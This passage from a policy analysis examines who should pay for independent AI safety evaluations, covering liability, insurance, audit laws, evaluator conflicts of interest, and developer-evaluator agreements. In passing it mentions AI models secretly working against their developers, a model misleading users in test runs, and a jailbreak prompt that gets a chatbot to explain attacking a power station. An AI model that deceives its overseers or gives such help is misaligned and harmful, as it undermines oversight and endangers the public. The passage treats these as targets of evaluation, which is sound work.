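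These results are theoretical, with no supporting data, and they depend on how the model is built. Tsoy points out that in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one business, a weak safety rule could backfire. Tsoy's model assumes perfect enforcement, covers safety training more directly than testing, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Its main measure of welfare also excludes harm to consumers from accidents. If the provider can underinvest even when harm to outsiders isn't counted, counting that harm should make the shortfall larger.

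### Liability, insurance and compulsory audits

A government can change the developer's calculation without paying for the evaluation by making developers compensate the people they harm, requiring them to carry insurance, or ordering them to buy an audit. The table applies the first two remedies to the $5 million evaluation, leaving out any commercial gain.

| Situation | Developer's gain from the evaluation | Does it buy? |
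|---|---|---|
| It bears 5% of the $5 billion harm | $2.5 million | No |
| It is liable for all of the harm and can pay | $50 million | Yes |
| It is liable for all of the harm but has only $400 million | $4 million | No |
| It has only $400 million but must carry $2 billion of insurance | Up to $24 million | Yes, if the insurer rewards it |

Liability lets developers decide which tests are worth buying, and they usually know their own models better than a legislature does. It also gives them a reason to fix what they find. But courts act only after the harm, and someone has to prove that the model caused it. Liability may also discourage testing, since a bad result could become evidence against the company. And a company can't lose more than it owns, so the small developer in the table ignores most of the harm even under a perfect liability law.

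Compulsory insurance fills part of that gap. The small developer's insurer has $2 billion at stake, so the evaluation reduces its expected payouts by $20 million, and it can pass that saving on as a lower premium. The developer still has its own $400 million at risk above the insured amount, so the evaluation also reduces its expected loss by $4 million. Most countries require car insurance for the same reason, since many drivers couldn't pay for a serious crash.

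But the insurer has to know what a good evaluation is worth, and it has no claims history for AI catastrophes. Many businesses also rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Tomei and colleagues suggest that insurers might eventually pass some of this risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. Investors would still need someone to estimate the odds. If private insurers won't offer enough cover, a compulsory insurance law either shuts developers down or leaves the government to provide the rest.

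A compulsory audit can happen before any harm occurs, and it doesn't depend on the developer's assets or on anyone's estimate of how likely harm is. But lawmakers have to specify what the auditor should check, and a developer with no other incentive will buy the cheapest audit that qualifies. Compulsory audits therefore work better alongside liability than as a replacement for it.

### What lawmakers have required so far

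Illinois has the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. Each must hire a third party every year to audit it, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

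The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework and following it. The framework must explain how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and how it uses outsiders to assess that risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It sets no minimum for external testing, so a developer that commits to little external testing in its framework could do little and still pass its audit.

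The developer pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. From January 2027, large developers must also share the state's cost of administering the law. The companies that create the risk therefore pay almost the whole cost.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Failing to commission an audit can cost up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the audit cost $5 million and brought the developer only $2.5 million of benefit, a $1 million fine wouldn't persuade it to comply, but a $3 million fine would. A real compliance audit may well cost less than $5 million, and a lawsuit by the state's attorney general would also bring bad publicity. Only the attorney general can sue under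 the law. New York's frontier AI law also bars private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Illinois law leaves existing legal remedies in place, so victims may still be able to sue on other grounds.

The European Union comes closer to requiring outside tests of the models themselves. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to doing their own testing.

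The Code lets a developer skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer has looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. A shortage of evaluators therefore weakens the demand that the Code creates, and training more of them would make it harder for developers to use the second exception.

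The White House Accord of September 2026 calls for both internal and external auditors to assess safety, but it is voluntary and so creates no comparable obligation. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with President Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing". The accord leaves *f* in the rule unchanged and adds a little to *g*, because journalists, customers and investors can hold a broken promise against a company. That pressure is weakest when the public is paying attention to something else.

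A pending federal bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is much tougher and has two levels of outside checking. Developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough.

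The licensed organisation would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. It could lose its licence if models it had verified had inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. A developer that skipped the annual audit would face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. In the example, three days of penalties would make a $5 million audit worth buying.

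The FRONTIER Act is not yet law. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September its lead sponsor, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought the House might vote on a combined AI bill in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

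Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The bill has sponsors from both parties, and CBS News reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed it (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). A developer may prefer a rule that binds its rivals over a promise that only it keeps. But Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry, and the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

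### Why developers should pay first

A subsidy looks worthwhile in the original example. A grant of slightly more than $2.5 million would persuade the developer to buy the evaluation, which would prevent an expected $50 million of harm to the public.

But the grant changes only that one decision. The developer still bears only 5% of the harm when it decides how carefully to train the next model, when to release it and whether to spend $20 million on repairs. If it bore all of the harm, it would have a reason to make all of these decisions differently. Taxpayers, who include the potential victims, also fund the grant, so they are paying a company to check whether it is endangering them, whereas governments don't usually pay factories to test whether their emissions are poisonous.

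Funders also can't easily tell which developers they need to pay. The developer that expects an evaluation to bring it $3 million in customer trust would buy one anyway, but it has a strong incentive to tell a grant officer that it wouldn't. A compulsory audit works without anyone having to know which developers would have bought an evaluation themselves.

Making developers pay has drawbacks too. They may raise prices or release useful products later, and a fixed requirement is a heavier burden for a company with $600 million in revenue than for one with $60 billion. In a paper, Bogen and co-authors warn of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from newcomers. Liability laws also take years to settle in the courts, and Illinois won't require an audit until 2028. A temporary subsidy could therefore make sense until a law takes effect, especially for work that prepares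 evaluators for the demand the law will create. It is much harder to justify a subsidy as a permanent substitute for making developers pay.

The case for public money is stronger where the developer can't reasonably pay. Some small developers are in this position, but anyone who can afford a training run above the Illinois threshold can probably afford a $5 million evaluation. A university group with a specialised biology model may not be able to, even if the model is dangerous. The Illinois law wouldn't cover that model because it applies only to large, general-purpose models. A grant could pay for the test without forcing the group to close, though it makes sense to fund tests only for models that could plausibly cause serious harm.

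A large company that releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can pay for testing beforehand, and the FRONTIER Act would treat releasing the weights as a change that may call for a new risk assessment. But other people can then modify the model and share thousands of versions. Those responsible may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, so there may be nobody to sue, insure or audit. Evaluators don't need permission to test a downloadable model, so a lack of money is more likely to be the main obstacle than with a closed model. A public grant for testing the most widely used versions could produce results that no one else has a reason to buy.

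Finally, some harms would be larger than any company could pay for. An evaluation that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point avoids an expected $1 billion of harm. But a developer with $50 billion to lose would gain only $50 million from the evaluation, even if the law made the developer liable for all the harm. Insurance could cover a little more, but no insurer could pay a $1 trillion claim. A government therefore has to require testing for such dangers or do the testing itself.

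The government may have to do some of the testing itself because it depends on secret knowledge, for example of weapons. The Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer argues that outside evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He and a Republican colleague introduced a bill in November 2026 that would have the National Security Agency examine certain powerful models for up to 30 days before release, which could be extended by another 30. Taxpayers would not necessarily have to pay for such reviews. From January 2027, Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, and a federal agency could charge for its testing in the same way.

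## When the evaluated company chooses and pays its evaluator

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to be audited every year, but each developer will still choose and pay its own auditor. Many voluntary evaluations use the same arrangement, known as evaluated-party-pays. A market like this can have many sellers and repeat customers and still produce unreliable findings.

The developer usually chooses the evaluator and controls what the evaluator earns, sees and publishes. It can bias the result through any of these, even if everyone involved behaves honestly.

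### How an honest evaluation can mislead

Suppose four competent evaluators, each using a different method, would estimate the chance that a model would help an amateur make a pathogen at 2%, 4%, 7% and 11%, an average of 6%. A developer that knows the methods well enough to guess which evaluator's estimate would be lowest can hire that evaluator, who will honestly report 2%.

Payment most influences judgement calls. If a model misleads its user in 3 of 200 test runs, an evaluator can describe that as a warning sign or as noise, and a developer may be more likely to rehire an evaluator who calls it noise. This pressure can affect evaluators who aren't aware of it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's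 interests.

Limited access can also make a model look safer than it is. The evaluator can list the limits in its report, but many readers will read only the conclusion.

A developer that controls publication can choose which findings to release after the work is done. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that several outside groups had tested its o3 model, and added, "Where possible and relevant, we report on their findings". A company that decides what is relevant can leave out a criticism without editing the evaluator's report. If five groups test a model and the developer publishes only the three favourable reports, readers will see unanimous approval.

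Developers do give up some of this control. OpenAI describes its independent testing as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods, but OpenAI still chooses the teams.

### When leniency is good business

Let *V* be the profit an evaluator expects from future work for a developer. Call its chance of getting that work *q*₁ after a lenient report and *q*₂ after a strict one. Let *p* be the chance that someone exposes a lenient report and *D* the cost to the evaluator if they do. Leniency pays if:

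(*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *V* > *p* × *D*

Suppose, using invented figures, that the future work is worth $2 million in profit, and the evaluator has a 90% chance of getting it after a lenient report and a 60% chance after a strict one. Leniency then adds $600,000 in expected profit. If the chance of exposure is 5% and exposure would cost $5 million, the expected penalty is $250,000, so the evaluator can expect to make $350,000 more by being lenient.

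Competition among evaluators can make this worse. A developer has to put up with a strict evaluator if it is the only qualified one, but can easily replace it if there are ten to choose from, which lowers *q*₂. New evaluators therefore improve supply but may weaken independence. Competition would reward strictness if developers' customers could recognise a strict test and paid more for models that had passed one.

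The inequality also suggests two remedies. One is to have someone other than the company assign the evaluator, which makes *q*₁ equal to *q*₂, so the evaluator gains nothing by being lenient. The other is to have someone repeat a fifth of the tests, which raises the chance of exposure to 20% and the expected penalty to $1 million, more than the evaluator gains from leniency.

### The experiment in Gujarat

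Duflo and colleagues tried both remedies together in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

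The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and audit prices supported this. Plants in the existing system that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half stayed in the existing system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

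- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

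Near the end, the engineers also made unannounced checks on plants in the existing system, where they measured suspended particles, a form of air pollution. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and an auditor inventing a number would probably choose one just below it.

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Engineers' re-checks |
|---|---|---|
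| Existing system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the existing system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but, as the table shows, didn't end them. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the reformed one, so the improvement came from changing firms' incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

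The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner waste water from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is consistent with how the regulator set penalties. It kept the harshest ones for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think the readings were genuine.

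The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each part contributed. The best clue is that the pollution auditors reported in the reformed group had been falling, then jumped when the accuracy bonus began. But the researchers didn't randomise the bonus's timing, so another change that year might have caused the jump.

### What would carry over to AI

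Central payment and outside assignment would be easy to copy, at least in principle. Re-checking a model might be easier than re-checking emissions, because a second evaluator can test exactly the same saved version, whereas emissions vary from day to day.

When a re-check disagrees with the original evaluation, the reason can be hard to determine. Two engineers using the same equipment on the same chimney should get nearly the same reading, but two good red-teamers may find quite different flaws, and the one who finds fewer may have been unlucky rather than lenient. Re-checks therefore suit standardised tests of a model's abilities better than open-ended red-teaming, and they are weaker still as a check on an overall opinion about how a company manages risk.

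Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the first year, all certified to do the same job. A fund that assigned AI evaluators at random might send a hacking specialist to assess a biology model. To avoid this, it would have to choose randomly within each specialty, and some specialties have only a few credible organisations.

The biggest difference is legal. A plant in Gujarat that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, and the regulator regularly punished plants for violations. Without that threat, honest audits might have had no effect on pollution. A frontier developer that takes part voluntarily can reject an evaluator it doesn't like. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. The general lesson about incentives seems robust, but it doesn't justify expecting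 an 80% improvement from a pooled fund for AI.

### Credit ratings before 2008

The financial crisis is a closer parallel to AI in one respect, because the harm took years to appear. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy analyst Keller Scholl describes how banks bundled loans and paid credit rating agencies to judge how safe the bundles were. If an agency's analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. The government had certified the agencies, but they still gave high ratings to bundles that turned out to be risky.

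Scholl argues that the agencies had little reason to act differently. A strict agency would have lost business immediately, while a lenient one faced penalties that were years away and never large enough to threaten its survival. In the inequality above, *V* was large and *p* × *D* was small.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite provide better evidence than the collapse itself. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. These comparisons can't rule out every other explanation, but the results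 are what we would expect if payment influenced judgement.

In 2008, New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront. An agency could then give an unwelcome rating without losing the fee for that job, although it could still lose the client's next job. A rule that AI developers must pay their evaluators in advance would have the same limitation.

Unlike in credit rating, some of the best-known organisations in AI evaluation don't depend on clients' fees. But buyers' incentives may be worse in AI. An investor who buys an overrated bundle loses money, so investors at least want accurate ratings. Scholl points out that some AI buyers may prefer a lightly checked model, because they take the light checking as a sign that the developer focuses on useful features, and they don't bear most of the risk.

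### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic said it would divide outside evaluators into three tiers, according to Reuters. Evaluators in the lowest tier would carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier would get more information and could publish without approval, though Anthropic could remove certain details. Those in the top tier would have similar publication rights and nearly the same access as an employee.

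METR was the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information. METR has promised to describe the scope and limits of its work in its report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

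These terms are much better than letting reviewers publish only what the company likes, and they seem to have taken some bargaining. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more flexible.

SecureBio started in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights afterwards. Starting with a small project is reasonable, but the prospect of promotion to a higher tier gives SecureBio a reason to keep Anthropic happy during the review. Basing promotion on fixed criteria, such as good security and punctual work, would weaken that incentive.

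Anthropic compared METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Like those inspectors, METR has daily access, but Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

Even when an evaluator can publish freely, readers can't check everything. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an earlier project, explains that Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence that wasn't public, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR tried to indicate where such evidence had influenced its conclusions, but it didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. Outsiders had to trust METR on those points, which made its independence more important.

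### OpenAI's four agreements

The agreements that OpenAI signed in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are narrower. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports. They will examine specific claims, for example that training didn't reward models for secretly working against their developers, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

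OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. This helps, but readers may still see a serious accusation without the evidence for it. They would then have to decide whether to believe Apollo, and OpenAI could deny the accusation without having to account for the evidence.

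Under another rule, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning, but there is no written record. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement that affected its conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

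OpenAI also selects which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. An employee with a complaint about the company is unlikely to raise it under those terms. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told the station that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

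METR has more freedom within its project. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access and resources.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers looks a lot like contracting. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a possible sale to the company under evaluation is a conflict of interest that a rule about fees would not cover.

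### Who pays in each case

| Evaluator | What it examines | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | METR's donors |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Part of a risk report | Not reported |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Models, safeguards and alignment | Anthropic |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment in a large training run, and monitoring | METR's donors |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI | Not reported |
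| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Not reported |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations | Not reported |

The payment for Faculty is part of the Accenture agreement. METR refuses company money for both of its projects, as it did for the Hugging Face investigation. ITPro describes the work of all four assessors at OpenAI without mentioning a fee for any of them.

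A fee wouldn't make Apollo Research's findings wrong, and Apollo may not depend heavily on OpenAI, since it has worked for other customers, including the UK AI Security Institute, which contracted it to develop tests for deception. But readers need to know whether Apollo hopes to renew a paid contract. Staufer and colleagues found the same omission in older evaluation reports. Each evaluator could fix it by stating in one sentence who paid, roughly what share of its income that represents, and whether more work is under discussion.

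### Donors have interests too

An evaluator that refuses developers' money still needs other funders, who may have interests of their own. A donor who owns shares in a developer could lose money if the evaluator criticised that developer, and gain if it criticised a rival. A donor who fears an AI catastrophe may be more willing to fund an evaluator that finds alarming results. Donors can also influence which risks anyone studies.

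METR has many donors, including the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, so it can more easily risk displeasing one. Its ban on donations from frontier developers' employees wouldn't by itself stop an outside investor in a developer from donating. METR publishes its main donors' names but not their investments, so readers can't use the list to check for stakes in developers.

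METR responds that independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research. It also promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments. It would be natural for METR to also disclose donors' known holdings in the company it is assessing. METR could also pay for the model access it now gets free, which would remove a financial tie to developers but leave less money for other work.

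Epoch AI relies more visibly on one source. According to its own list of grants, it received at least $34.6 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026. Epoch publishes the donor and amount for every donation of $70,000 or more, so outsiders can judge this dependence.

Donations usually influence an evaluator less than fees do. Donors who give general support commit the money before anyone knows the results of a particular test, and most don't sell the product being evaluated. But a large donor still decides whether to renew its support, so METR's refusal of company money doesn't rule out bias in its work.

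### Would licensed private auditors do better?

Andrew Freedman of Fathom wants the government to license private organisations to verify AI systems. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic made a similar proposal in 2023 and have since updated it. In Scholl's summary, the government would set safety outcomes and license organisations to check for them. Developers could choose to take part, and those that passed would get some protection from lawsuits. An organisation that failed to ensure those outcomes could lose its licence.

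The attraction is that elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable while specialists competed to find better ways to measure it. Freedman argues that this would "insulate the facts" from political choices. Hadfield and Clark would also let the private regulator impose meaningful penalties on a developer. Without that power, its only serious threat would be to withdraw certification, and it would lose a customer by doing so.

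Scholl thinks the licensed organisations would repeat the history of the rating agencies. Developers would shop for the fastest and cheapest one, so each organisation would check only the legal minimum. He also doubts that separating facts from politics works, since vaccines are safe but remain a political issue. On the threat of losing a licence, he notes that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left. The same problem would arise in AI, where revoking one evaluator's licence might leave nobody able to test for a particular danger.

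Random assignment is the obvious remedy for shopping around, but Scholl objects that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. The experience in Gujarat suggests an answer, since auditors there couldn't compete for clients but could earn more in the second year by being accurate. A government could similarly give more assignments to evaluators that did well in re-checks or found more of the flaws an examiner had planted in a model. Evaluators would then still compete, but to satisfy the examiner instead of the developer.

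Whether this arrangement works depends on how well anyone can measure an evaluator's accuracy before a disaster. If planted flaws and repeated tests are a good guide to accuracy, a regulator can punish leniency within months. Otherwise, it will learn about bad evaluations only after the harm is done, as investors did with bad credit ratings. At present, measuring accuracy looks feasible for narrow technical tests but doubtful for broad judgements about a company's safety.

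The protection from lawsuits is harder to defend. It is meant to persuade developers to volunteer, but it also reduces the share of any harm they have to pay for. A developer with a lenient certificate would then have less reason to be careful than one with no certificate. A mandatory scheme wouldn't need this protection to get developers to take part.

### A pooled fund, step by step

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would then choose and pay the evaluators. They compare this to a German association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865. The association was the forerunner of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars, among other things.

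The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. Each company might then contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is about $10 million for a company that spends $19 billion and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion. Philanthropists could add to the total.

A formula, unlike a negotiated fee, prevents a developer from paying less after a bad report unless it also invests less. But a company can still leave a voluntary fund. If five companies contribute equally, each can threaten to withdraw a fifth of the budget. To prevent this, contributors would have to commit several years' money in advance, or a law would have to make the payments compulsory.

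An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute initially managed independently, is a precedent. The nonprofit would set conditions for evaluators, such as a record of good red-teaming and strong security, and approve a range of methods that could change with the technology. It would also move evaluators to a different company after a fixed period.

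Koivula and Tlaie want to protect evaluators with a confidential channel for reporting interference, penalties for companies that retaliate, and a second person to check important work. They also point out conflicts of interest besides the fee. An evaluator's staff may own shares in a developer where they used to work, or hope to get a job at one.

The fund would stop any single developer from rewarding a friendly evaluator, but developers could still pursue their shared interests. All of them would prefer cheap, predictable tests that their models can pass. They could push for such tests when the fund decides which methods to approve, even if they had no say in who evaluates whom. Companies that pay into the fund should therefore be able to give technical advice but not hold a majority on the board or a veto over methods.

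Gujarat's old system already had some of these safeguards, certified auditors and a three-year limit on working for the same plant, but its auditors still invented readings. Koivula and Tlaie's plan would be stronger if the fund also paid a separate team to repeat a random sample of evaluations. With a budget of $100 million, the fund could set aside $10 million for this.

### What money can't buy

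A fund can hire an excellent evaluator, but it can't make OpenAI share its Slack messages. Access has often depended more on a developer's willingness than on funding. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, companies gave METR some non-public access and free computing for its early evaluations, but made no formal commitment to keep providing access. METR now has much more access at Anthropic, without having paid for it.

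Suppose a pooled fund triples the budget for testing a new model, but the developer still gives the evaluator access only a week before release. The evaluator could send more people and run more tests at once, but it couldn't observe how the model behaves over a month or question the engineers who trained it. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that evaluators need sufficient access and suggest secure test environments to protect trade secrets. Developers that join the fund should therefore have to agree to minimum terms, such as how many days an evaluator gets, which versions of the model it can test and whom it can interview in private. If developers won't agree to these terms, only the law can impose them.

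A safe harbour, which protects people from punishment for testing a system in good faith, is a cheaper way to open released models to evaluators whom the developer didn't choose. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven major developers and found that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. Their terms of service often prohibited safety research, and companies could respond by closing a researcher's account or taking legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour. Company policies and the US Department of Justice already give some protection to people who look for security flaws in ordinary software.

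Suppose a graduate student discovers a prompt that makes a popular chatbot explain how to attack a power station. If the terms of service forbid such tests, the student risks losing the account needed to finish the research and may keep quiet. With a safe harbour, the student could report the flaw, give the developer time to fix it and then publish. The developer would no longer decide who tests its model or whether the public hears about the result.

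A carelessly written law could also protect attackers who claim to be researchers. Lawmakers could limit that risk by protecting only people who report flaws promptly, avoid real customers' data and withhold instructions that would help a criminal. The law would also need to address account closures, because researchers who are protected from lawsuits still can't continue testing if the company closes their accounts.

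A safe harbour would help independent red-teaming of released models the most. It would do little for audits, incident investigations or tests before release, because it wouldn't give anyone access to company records or unreleased models. It also wouldn't pay researchers for their time, but any later grant for independent testing would achieve more, because a developer couldn't end the project by closing a researcher's account.

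## The conditions public money should meet

Finance ministries already have rules for deciding when to spend public money on something private buyers might pay for. Officials wrote them with railways and research grants in mind, but most apply just as well to AI evaluation.

### What governments already ask

UK departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) when they plan significant spending. Officials seeking money must explain why businesses, households and charities can't achieve the result themselves. The reason can be a market failure or fairness between groups or places. HM Treasury lists five market failures: public goods, externalities, imperfect information, market power and failures to coordinate.

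Of the five, market power best describes frontier developers' control over evaluators' time and access.

The official must also describe "business as usual", meaning what would happen without the new spending. Some testing would still go on, because Illinois will require audits from 2028, Accenture has a contract to fulfil, and donors have promised METR money. Comparing a grant with no testing at all would therefore overstate its benefits. HM Treasury calls results that would have happened anyway "deadweight" and results that the spending causes "additionality". It also tells officials to raise their cost estimates and lower their benefit estimates, because appraisers tend to be too optimistic.

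The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) splits its guidance between Circular A-4, for regulations, and Circular A-94, for federal programmes. OMB restored the 2003 edition of A-4 in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Two months later its director, Vought (2025), restored the 1992 edition of A-94 in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. According to PolicyRisk's summary, A-4 requires an agency planning a major rule to identify the market failure or other problem that justifies it and to show that the benefits justify the costs. The Green Book covers both rules and programmes, but because the US has separate guidance for each, someone designing a grant there may never ask whether a rule would be cheaper.

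The EU's treaty bans state aid in principle, because subsidies can distort competition between member countries, but allows exceptions, according to the European Commission's 2021 draft *Framework for State aid for research and development and innovation*. The Commission adopted the final framework in October 2022. Governments grant most research aid under a quicker set of rules, the General Block Exemption Regulation, according to Lexxion's *Draft New RDI Framework*. That regulation lets governments pay certain kinds of aid without asking the Commission first.

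EARTO, an association of European research organisations, summarises the conditions for this quicker route, two of which matter most here. Aid must have an "incentive effect", meaning it leads the recipient to do something it would not otherwise have done. A developer that has already signed a contract with an evaluator can hardly claim that it needs aid to hire one. Aid must also be proportionate, or no larger than necessary. In the earlier example of five developers who were $1 million short of the price of a $6 million method, a $1 million grant would be proportionate and a $6 million grant would not.

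The block exemption expires on 31 December 2026. The Commission plans to replace it before then (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils overhaul of state aid rules to streamline competition safeguards*, 2026), but universities were still commenting on a draft in late October (The Guild, *Universities call for smarter State aid rules to strengthen Europe’s innovation capacity*, 2026). The draft would make it easier to fund testing facilities. It would also drop the duty to evaluate large aid schemes afterwards, so governments would be freer to repeat schemes that didn't work.

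### Six questions

The official tests overlap enough to reduce to six questions.

| Question | Nearest official version |
|---|---|
| Which failure would the money correct? | The "case for change" (UK); a market failure or other problem (US) |
| How large is the failure? | Costs and benefits compared with business as usual (UK); benefits that justify the costs (US) |
| Would a rule or private pooling correct it more cheaply? | A wide list of options (UK); aid that is "appropriate" (EU) |
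| Would the money add activity? | Additionality (UK); incentive effect (EU) |
| Could the government do worse than the market? | Adjustments for risk and optimism (UK); limits on harm to trade (EU) |
| When does the funding end? | Time-limited objectives (UK); regular evaluation (EU) |

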